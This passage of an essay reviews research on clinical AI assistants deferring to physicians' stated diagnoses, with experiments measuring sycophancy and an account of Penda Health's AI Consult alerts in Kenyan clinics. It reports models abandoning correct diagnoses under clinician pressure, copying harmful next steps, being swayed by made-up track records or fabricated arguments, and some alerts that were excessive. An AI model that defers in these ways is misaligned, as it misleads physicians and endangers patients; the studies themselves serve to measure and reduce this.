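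If we treat the two reviewers as interchangeable, these counts imply that one verdict of "likely" multiplied the odds of embolism by about 1.8, and a second by only about 1.4. Multiplying by 1.8 twice would therefore have overstated the risk. The second opinion still helped, perhaps because each reviewer made some careless errors that the other didn't.

The physician can make the same mistake in reverse. If the assistant lists heart failure first because she suggested it, and she takes the list as independent support, she has counted her own opinion twice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user makes this mistake if she doesn't know that the replies depend on her hypothesis. Her confidence rises because the replies fit the hypothesis that helped to produce them, but on average she gets no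 closer to the truth.

They tested the idea on 557 members of the public, who had to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with no special instructions. A number game is very different from clinical practice, and physicians get test results that don't depend on what they told the software. Still, the breathless man's physician might not order the decisive test if the assistant's list has already reassured her.

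### Does the physician always know more?

Many physicians would object to this arithmetic because they have seen the patient and the software hasn't. Seeing him does give them information the model lacks. The physician can press on the man's calf, watch whether he can lie flat and ask how the breathlessness began, perhaps long before anyone types the findings into the record.

Such findings can matter a great deal. The man gets 1.5 points on the Wells score for the operation in his record. If his swollen calf also hurts when she presses on it, he gets another 3, and with a total of 4.5, embolism is classed as likely. So what she learns by examining him may count against her own hypothesis, and the assistant can't tell from "I think this is heart failure" whether she checked his calf.

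Examination is also less reliable than the objection suggests. Long, Koyfman and Gottlieb (2019), in *Diagnosis of Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department*, note that its findings are often neither sensitive nor specific, so they are absent in many real cases and present in patients with other diseases. In *PrehospitaL Ultrasound in Undifferentiated DyspnEa (PreLUDE)*, critical care physicians examined 214 breathless patients before they reached hospital and recorded what they suspected. A committee later decided that 87 of the patients had acute heart failure, which the physicians had suspected in only 58% of them. When the physicians added an ultrasound scan of the heart and lungs, they changed their classification of a quarter of all patients, and their overall accuracy improved.

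Even so, the physicians' opinions were informative. The published figures imply that they also suspected heart failure in roughly one in eight patients who didn't have it, so their suspicion multiplied the odds of heart failure by four or five. That is higher than the invented ratio of 2, though it compares heart failure with every other cause of breathlessness, not with embolism specifically. They presumably also based some of their judgement on the patient's history, which a model might already have. If we use a ratio of 5 anyway, the man's chance of embolism falls to about 4%, which is still above the threshold for a test.

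The weight should also depend on the physician's experience. According to the review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, physicians tend to judge the probability of embolism more accurately as they gain experience, and it is less clear how well beginners do. An assistant often won't know how experienced a physician is.

Sometimes the assistant has information that the physician lacks. The nurse's note about the calf is further down the record, and she may not have read it. If she hasn't, her opinion doesn't account for the calf finding, and the assistant should give that finding full weight in addition to her opinion. If she has read the note, examined the leg and still favours heart failure, she may know of a harmless explanation, such as an old injury, so her opinion deserves more weight on this point. Because the same stated diagnosis can justify quite different answers depending on whether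 she has seen the calf, it would be more useful for the assistant to ask her that than to estimate how much it should trust physicians in general.

### Measuring departures from Bayes' rule

The calculation above uses Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to measure sycophancy. The researchers ask a model how likely some outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true, and how likely it would be if the outcome were false. They use Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. They then ask the model for that probability directly and call the difference between the two probabilities its Bayesian error. Since they compare the model with its own figures, they don't need to know the right answer.

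The last question has three versions. In the first, nobody gives an opinion; in the second, a named stranger predicts the outcome; and in the third, the user does ("I believe..."). The difference between the first and third versions is the total effect of the opinion, and the difference between the second and third is the part that depends on its being the user's. Including the stranger makes a big difference to the results for some models. With the simplest way of asking, GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 on a log-odds scale, where doubling the odds would be 0.69, but 0.32 of that movement also appeared with the stranger. Without the stranger version, all of the movement would have been attributed to the opinion being the user's. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, almost all of the movement did depend on the opinion being the user's.

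All the models the researchers report on shifted further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger, but this didn't always make their answers less consistent with Bayes' rule. Some models respond too weakly to evidence. Suppose a model's own figures imply that a high BNP result should raise the probability of heart failure to 85%, but it gives 75%. The physician then mentions that she suspects heart failure, and the estimate rises to 83%. The error has shrunk only because her opinion happened to shift the estimate in the right direction, and it would have shifted it the same way if the BNP had been normal. Atwell and colleagues call this "compensatory distortion". In GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion increased the error where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it by about as much where the model had underreacted. The average error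 hardly changed, so a test that reported only the average could miss the sycophancy.

BASIL would need some changes before anyone used it on clinical assistants. Its tasks were forecasting how conversations end and judging what is moral or culturally acceptable, and most of the models were small. More fundamentally, its Bayesian answer accounts for the evidence but not the opinion. That is reasonable if the opinion comes from someone with no special knowledge, but if it comes from a physician who has just examined the patient, the method would count warranted deference as error. One could fix this by treating the physician's statement as evidence too, and asking the model how often physicians would diagnose heart failure in patients with each disease. One would also have to replace the stranger with a colleague who had examined the same patient. Even a model that passed could be wrong, because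 its answers might be consistent with a bad initial estimate.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) leaves out expert opinion. It measures how far a model's answers follow the user's attitude, using claims on which users are unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. A score of 20 means that the answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance, measured in log-odds. The paper gives a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis as an example of someone who isn't being sycophantic.

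The ideal score is zero for the questions in the general sycophancy test, but higher for a clinical assistant. If a physician is 90% confident in heart failure over embolism, and her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2, an assistant following Bayes' rule would score about 32. GLM-5.2, the most deferential of the flagship models tested, scored 28 in conversation. So a low score on a general sycophancy test can't show that a model gives physicians' opinions the right weight, and may even mean that it gives them too little.

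### Judging the update or the result

Suppose the assistant lowers its probability of embolism to 10% after hearing the physician's opinion, and the man turns out to have a clot. Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct, because good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true. This seems right for a single case. Among patients correctly given a 10% probability, one in ten will have an embolism, and in each of those cases the assistant will seem afterwards to have deferred too much. Reviewers of doctors' errors make the same mistake of judging by outcome when they find more bias in a work-up after learning that it ended badly.

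Nobody can look up how strongly a physician's opinion supports a diagnosis. Shapira and colleagues concede that the quantities in Bayes' rule are usually unknown in conversation. They also decline to say how much weight a claim of expertise should get, which they think depends on the system's role and the stakes. A developer who judged an assistant's updates only by how well the physician's opinion supported them could therefore defend almost any amount of deference by assuming a suitable likelihood ratio.

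Outcomes across many patients can supply the missing figure. Of the patients to whom the assistant gives a 10% chance of embolism after hearing a physician's opinion, about one in ten should have one. If three in ten do, the assistant is probably giving physicians too much weight, even if each answer looked sensible. If almost none do, it is probably giving them too little. One would have to check this separately for physicians who examined the patient and those who only read the record, because an assistant that gave both groups equal weight could be wrong about each and still look accurate overall.

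## What models do when a clinician states a diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how a clinician's opinion changes a model's answer. They used the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which hospital physicians describe a difficult case and then work out the diagnosis. From 78 recent cases, a clinician selected the 61 that a reader could solve from the opening description. The researchers gave eight models each case up to the point where the physicians began to discuss it. Most of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and users can adjust how much the models reason. Counting each setting separately, the team tested 21 configurations.

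Every configuration answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions:

1. The model received the case alone.
2. It also received an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, which a medical student had extracted from the published discussion and a clinician had checked. The list always included the correct diagnosis.
3. It received the expert's diagnoses with the correct one deleted, plus next steps that an inexperienced clinician might order.

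Whenever the model received a clinician's list, its instructions told it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The researchers call the list without the correct diagnosis "adversarial", but it is milder than that sounds because nobody told the model that a wrong diagnosis was right. For the breathless man, the equivalent would be a note that listed heart failure, pneumonia and asthma but not embolism. Doctors often make this kind of omission, as Marx and colleagues found on Swiss wards.

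### How much the models copied

The share of answers that named at least three of the expert's diagnoses typically rose from 65.8% when the models worked alone to 93.5% when they had the expert's list. The share that named at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Two competent doctors will agree on many of the likely diseases but may order quite different tests, so a shift toward the clinician's next steps is a clearer sign of content steering than a shift toward the clinician's diagnoses.

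Some models copied the expert far more than others did. The share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in the model's answer rose by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 49 for a version of Qwen3 without reasoning. The share of the expert's next steps rose by 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 53 for GPT-4o, although both had the same instruction not to mimic the expert.

GPT-4o also copied from real clinicians. When the researchers gave it lists of diagnoses that participants had typed during the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of its answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

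### What the copying did to accuracy

The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 configurations improved. The list without the correct diagnosis lowered that share by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations.

Part of the gain must come from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model that reproduced it without reading the case would have scored perfectly. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The expert's list also made the models rank the correct diagnosis first more often in all 21 configurations, which is harder to achieve by copying because the model still has to choose among the items. But choosing from a short list that contains the answer is easier than coming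 up with the answer. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models diagnosed 76.9% of cases correctly with answer options and 57.0% without them. That gap is about as large as the gain from the expert's list, although the cases and models were different.

The loss falls on physicians who have missed the correct diagnosis, and they are the ones who need the model. Physicians who have already listed it learn little when the model repeats it. It would therefore also be a mistake to subtract the loss from the gain and conclude that clinicians should always share their thinking. GPT-5, working alone with its reasoning turned off, included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of answers, compared with 65.1% after it read a list that omitted the diagnosis. In terms of the earlier inequality, a physician who states an incomplete list lowers *d*, the share of her errors that the assistant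 can challenge.

The loss from a clinician's omission varied widely by model, from serious in the older ones to rather small in the better ones of late 2025. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2. With more reasoning, GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing.

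Two objections to these numbers are fairly weak. The researchers constructed the clinician's mistake, but they got similar results when they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with 25 answers in which real clinicians had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The models may also have read the published cases during training, but a model that remembered the answer should have been more likely to keep it, so memory would make the loss look smaller than it is. The researchers also found no consistent difference between cases published before and after each model's training data ended.

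### Repeating harmful next steps

For the misleading condition, the researchers wrote between three and six bad next steps per case, such as an unnecessary invasive procedure or a test that would delay the right one. Clinicians rated how much harm each could do on a World Health Organization scale. "Mild" means the patient would need at most minor treatment, and "death" means the step would probably cause or hasten it. The table gives the share of these steps that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers after the model had read them.

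| Configuration | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 21 | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

In 14 configurations, the rate fell steadily as the potential harm rose, so most models filtered the worst suggestions to some extent. The last column is less precise than the others because it covers only 27 steps, judging by the published percentages.

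These rates are alarming, but they are higher than a physician would see in a single answer, because a step counts even if it appeared in only one of 20 attempts. On average, only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of a model's answers, so discarding the steps that recur less often partly solves the problem.

The table also includes harmful steps that a model would have recommended without seeing the physician's plan. Lopez and colleagues subtracted this baseline and found that seeing the plan raised overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 points for GPT-4o, but by no more than about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's row therefore mostly reflects copying, while Gemini 3 Pro's seems to reflect occasional errors it makes on its own. Hiding the physician's plan would help a lot with GPT-4o but hardly at all with Gemini 3 Pro.

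### When the clinician argues back

In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the clinician dispute the model's answer instead of only supplying a list. They took conversations in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis. It picked correctly between 38% and 68% of the time, depending on the configuration. The clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. Each argument included five supporting points that fitted the case.

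Corrigibility is the share of a model's initially wrong diagnoses that it corrects after the clinician argues for the right one. Resilience is the share of its initially right diagnoses that it keeps after the clinician argues for a wrong one. An ideal assistant would score 100% on both.

| Configuration | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.0% |
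| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 93–94% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% |

The researchers call the first three configurations conformist because they adopted the clinician's diagnosis whether or not it was correct. They call the last two dogmatic, meaning that they kept their own answer whatever evidence anyone offered. Configurations with high corrigibility often had low resilience, but most configurations moved more readily towards the correct diagnosis than away from it.

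The likelihood ratios from the previous section show what a physician could learn from such an argument. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's view 100% of the time when she was right and 97% of the time when she was wrong. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence that she is right. GPT-5's responses are more informative. Without reasoning, its agreement is about twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, and its refusal to change is about four times as likely when she is wrong as when she is right. With reasoning, agreement becomes the more informative response. It is about four times as likely when she is right, while refusal is only about 1.3 times as likely when she is wrong, because the model refuses most of the time in both cases.

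That is a serious drawback in an assistant meant to push back. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to talk out of a correct diagnosis, but a physician can't infer much from its resistance. The comparison is rough, because the cases a model first gets wrong are presumably harder than those it gets right. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that, under pressure from an authority, models often used their written reasoning to justify the user's wrong suggestion. Its results suggest that simpler reasoning may hold up better against experts, so the effect seen in GPT-5 may not hold for other models.

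In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model was more likely to accept a clinician's wrong diagnosis if it was plausible than if the case contradicted it or an expert would never have listed it. Llama 3.3 was the exception and accepted nearly everything. GPT-4o followed the pattern, but when given a diagnosis that an experienced clinician wouldn't have considered, it still gave up a correct one 78.5% of the time.

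### Bare assertions and Claude

A clinician's reasons made some models more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis and others less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 45.7% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when she just named a disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Claude Opus 4.5 also abandoned fewer when the clinician gave reasons, but the difference was smaller and disappeared when the model had a large reasoning budget.

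Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons may prompt these models to examine the case more critically, while they may treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement. They didn't test this explanation, and another experiment is slight evidence against it. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user who didn't pose as a clinician questioned models' diagnoses in 897 written cases over four increasingly sceptical messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its diagnosis in only 44% of cases after the first message, which expressed only mild confusion, and in 16% after all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept theirs in more than 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have revised its answers at almost any sign of doubt, whoever expressed it.

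Busy physicians tend to type short messages, such as "I think this is heart failure," that state a diagnosis without arguing for it. An evaluation that uses only well-argued challenges would underestimate the effect of these messages on a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The same wrong diagnosis from clinicians and neighbours

Lopez and colleagues always attributed the opinion to a clinician, so their results don't show whether the clinician's status made a difference. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of status on 1,035 cases, most of them from medical exams and question banks. They gave each model the findings over several messages and asked for a diagnosis. Then they told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. This message contained no new findings, and the model was free to give no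 diagnosis.

All seven models were less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after hearing from clinicians, compared with 15 after hearing from neighbours. In 88% of those 116 cases, the replacement was the disease the clinicians had named. GPT-5-mini withdrew another 43 correct diagnoses without offering a replacement. Every model replaced correct diagnoses with wrong ones more often than it withdrew them, although an assistant that said it was unsure would probably do a physician less harm.

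The two messages differed in wording as well as source, so the researchers ran a control on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of who was giving the advice. The model's accuracy was 64.9% when the adviser was described as a clinician and 71.8% when the adviser was described as a lay person. This 7-point gap is about half the 14 points that the main experiment implies for the same model. The clinician's status therefore has a real effect, but the main experiment overstates it, and may also do so for the other six models, which didn't have this control.

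It is reasonable for a model to defer somewhat more to a clinician than to a neighbour. The advice in this experiment was always wrong, so any deference reduced accuracy, but the same deference might have raised accuracy with clinicians who were usually right. Med42-8B, a small medical model, got about 42% of cases right after the neighbours' advice and about 8% after the clinicians'. A gap that large is much harder to defend, because it would make sense only if clinicians were almost never wrong.

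All four medical models in the experiment had larger gaps on the main set of exam cases than the three general-purpose ones. Medical training may explain this, but Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after such training. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, and the medical version changed its diagnosis less often when a patient insisted on a wrong one. Medical training may make a model less responsive to patients and more responsive to doctors, though no single experiment has compared responses to both.

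The accuracy figures are probably too high. GPT-5-mini marked the open-ended answers that simple rules couldn't score, and two resident physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. The comparisons between clinicians and neighbours should be less affected, since the same model marked both. The marking by GPT-5.1 in the study by Lopez and colleagues looks more reliable, because a clinician's check found precision and recall of 95% or above.

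### Panels of five clinicians

Because real records often contain more than one opinion, Fang and colleagues gave the models the opinions of five clinicians. Between one and four of them supported the correct diagnosis, and the rest supported the wrong one. All seven models became more accurate with each additional clinician who supported the correct diagnosis.

Merely mentioning the right disease might explain some of this improvement. To check, the researchers held the earlier conversation constant for three models and added a version that named both diagnoses without saying how many clinicians supported each.

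| Final accuracy | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong diagnosis named | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| Both named, no votes given | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| 1 of 5 supports the correct one | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

Telling GPT-5-mini the right diagnosis helped it a lot, but adding that only one clinician in five supported that diagnosis removed most of the benefit, even though the clinical findings stayed the same.

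Favoring the diagnosis that the most clinicians gave is reasonable if they reached their views separately, but the prompts did not include that information. A model that does this could therefore make a serious error when several notes in a record repeat one triage label.

When only one clinician supported the correct diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases if it read a summary of the votes and 63.8% if it read five separate statements. This is mildly encouraging, since records consist of separate notes. GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly differed between the two formats. Fang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the panels, with just 50 cases, and its accuracy rose from 62% when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis to 96% when four did.

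### When the model can see the image

Models often accept a user's wrong answer even when they have a medical image to check it against. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions about 2,122 medical images, adding messages in which a patient, a medical student or a physician favoured a wrong option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the commercial model that did this least, chose the user's wrong option in 46% of cases, and GPT-4.1 chose it in 59%. Two of the four specialised medical models chose it in more than 97% of cases.

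These rates are too high to use as estimates of sycophancy in practice. The researchers kept only the messages that had produced agreement in early trials. They also counted every answer that matched the user's wrong option, including answers the model would have given anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 43% of the questions wrong when nobody offered an opinion, and with one to four wrong options per question, some of those errors will have matched the user's option by chance.

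Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are more suggestible when the opinion appears authoritative, but their figures for the stronger models fit this conclusion less well. GPT-4.1 agreed with overconfident physicians 50% of the time and with patients who cited something they had read online 63% of the time.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a cleaner comparison. Five models were given 100 cases with images and 100 described in text, all in Turkish. The tests were run in March 2026 on the public websites of ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, with optional reasoning modes off. With no hint, the models were right in 58.8% of cases. When the prompt added that a radiologist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis, they were right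 in 35.5%. The same wrong diagnosis had a smaller effect when it wasn't attributed to a radiologist. Human specialists marked the answers and rarely disagreed, so machine marking can't explain the result.

Whether the case included an image made no clear difference overall. Without a hint, the models stated slightly higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. After the radiologist's opinion, their average confidence fell from about 90% to 77% and was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A physician therefore couldn't use stated confidence to tell which answers had merely followed the radiologist.

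Gemini 3 fell from 65.0% to 32.5% in this experiment, one of the largest drops, although Gemini 3 Pro had been the least affected by misleading lists in the Case Records. The tasks and settings differed, and stating outright that a specialist has reached a wrong diagnosis is a stronger push than an omission. A hospital that chose a model based on either ranking could easily be disappointed.

### Hints in exam questions

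Arthur Perry and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions like those in orthopaedic surgeons' training exams (*Current Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models Exhibit Sycophantic Behavior in Orthopaedic Contexts*, *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*). The models were right 78% of the time without a hint and 48% of the time with an incorrect one.

With correct hints, accuracy fell to 71%, though the fall could easily be due to chance. If the models were simply following hints, correct ones should have raised their scores, but there may have been too few questions to give a stable answer. Both models are also well behind current ones, so the drop from 78% to 48% is better read as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of its present size.

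The same researchers planted false information in summaries of well-known orthopaedic papers. The models corrected 97% of the distorted statistics but repeated 99% of the false claims about who had said what.

### Seniority, track record and newer models

If a model treats a physician's opinion as evidence, it should give more weight to a specialist than to a student. Several experiments have found that models do. In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 38 points on exam questions when a board-certified physician endorsed the correct answer, but almost nothing when a first-year medical student did. Models also followed wrong answers more often, and with more confidence, as the endorser's expertise rose.

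*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found the same gradient in newer models. The study put 308 exam-style questions to GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 and told them which answer a clinician had selected. When that answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student, 7.4% for an attending physician (a fully qualified senior doctor) and 14.4% for a specialist in the field. These low rates suggest that a bare statement of opinion has little effect on a good model when the question is fairly easy.

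The models did not always weight opinions sensibly, though. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was 4.2 points lower when a medical student selected the correct answer than when no opinion was given. A student's opinion may deserve little weight, but it shouldn't make a model less likely to choose the same answer unless students do worse than chance. GPT-4o was also more likely to switch its answer for a physician from the United States than for one from Cameroon, and for one at a prestigious hospital than for one at a rural hospital, even though the patient and the proposed answer were the same.

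A claimed track record had a larger effect. When told that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers when she was right and gave up 11.1% of its correct answers when she was wrong. Without that claim, the figures were 32.2% and 1.6%. An assistant should trust a physician with a good record more, and here the extra trust mostly helped. But the model never saw the nine cases, so anyone could have gotten the same deference by making them up.

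Reasons influenced models more than titles did. A specialist who gave no reasons got GPT-4o to correct 36.4% of its errors, while a medical student who gave valid reasons got it to correct 58.0%. Models should give reasons more weight than titles, but false reasons also swayed them. When Zhu and colleagues supplied a plausible but fabricated argument for a wrong answer, models abandoned about 30% of the answers they had first got right. A physician who has settled on the wrong diagnosis usually has reasons for it, so this test is closer to her conversation with an assistant than one in which the user only states a multiple-choice letter.

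The most favourable results come from *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a preprint that tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on treatment questions about 200 invented cases. Only 7.1% of responses were sycophantic, ranging from 2.4% to 15.3% across models. Each case had a unanimous correct treatment at the outset, which probably made the answers easier to defend than the diagnoses in the Case Records. Users posing as medical students obtained the most agreement, at 19.3%, reversing the usual pattern of greater deference to senior users. This reversal is harder to explain, but it means we can't assume every model defers most to the most senior person.

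Newer models seem less likely than GPT-4o to defer to a clinician, but much of the apparent progress could come from easier questions. GPT-4o changed its answer only 5.4% of the time on the exam questions when an attending physician gave an opinion without arguing for it, but it abandoned 97% of its correct diagnoses in the Case Records when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. None of these studies ran that harder test on Claude Sonnet 5 or the strongest models of December 2026.

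## How physicians respond when an assistant disagrees

Suppose the assistant tells the breathless man's physician that he may have a clot. If she ignores a correct warning, he is no better off than he would have been without the assistant. If the warning is wrong, perhaps because an old injury explains his swollen calf, and she drops a correct diagnosis of heart failure, the assistant has made his care worse. Dismissing good challenges lowers *r*, the share of them that lead to the right course, while accepting bad ones raises *C*, the harm done by a needless challenge. She can't fix both problems just by trusting the assistant more or less, because she has to be able to tell its good challenges from its bad ones.

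Much of the best evidence on how clinicians respond when an assistant disagrees comes from AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Physicians in a well-equipped hospital might respond differently.

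### The version clinicians had to ask

In the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that they used it in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later. Interviews with staff suggested why use wasn't higher. Some clinicians consulted it only about complex or ambiguous cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Others complained of slow connections or advice to prescribe drugs unavailable in Kenya. Penda's Robert Korom told *Time* that clinicians didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need it.

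Physicians in Meyer's experiment were nearly as confident about the hard cases, which they mostly got wrong, as about the easier ones. If clinicians ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure, they will not consult the assistant about many of their errors.

Even clinicians who asked for the model's advice often changed nothing in response. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had pressed the button to request advice. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the notes. In 420 visits the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan, and in 362 of those the model had given helpful advice against it.

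The clinicians didn't seem to dislike the advice, giving a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated. High ratings for an assistant are therefore poor evidence that clinicians act on its recommendations.

### Green, yellow and red

Penda's second version, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe in detail, doesn't wait for a request. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of the main fields of the record (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

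- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or leave it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the plan as it is.

Penda first considered running the check only when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The same challenge can therefore have a lower *r* if it comes five minutes later.

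Penda's staff set the threshold for each colour by writing definitions and worked examples, rather than numerical cutoffs, into the model's instructions. They revised these after watching clinicians use the tool. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because clinicians can't sensibly choose tests without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but there were so many that acting on all of them would have drastically changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Penda added the green tick after testing showed that, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

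A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a useful yellow alert in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert flagged his high heart rate and suggested she check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. Without disputing her diagnosis, the alert drew attention to a finding that the cold didn't explain and suggested a check she could do in a minute. Njeri said she found about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and few of them wrong.

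### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the new version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

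After an introductory month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits, which implies that the raters found one in roughly a third of visits without the tool. That rate is much higher than the one in ten for hospital admissions, partly because the raters also counted missing secondary diagnoses. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood count that showed anaemia. After an alert, the clinician kept the original diagnosis and added anaemia.

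During the introductory month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was much smaller, at 6%, and could easily have been due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. They then recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop, but a capable model clearly wasn't enough by itself.

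A clinic that praises staff for clearing red alerts risks praising them for giving in to wrong ones, or for editing a note until the colour changes. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red alerts unresolved. That is ideal only if every red alert is right, and some were not. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

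Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while for clinicians without the tool it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning what to write to avoid alerts. But initial red alerts about treatment fell too, which is harder to explain by better note-taking alone.

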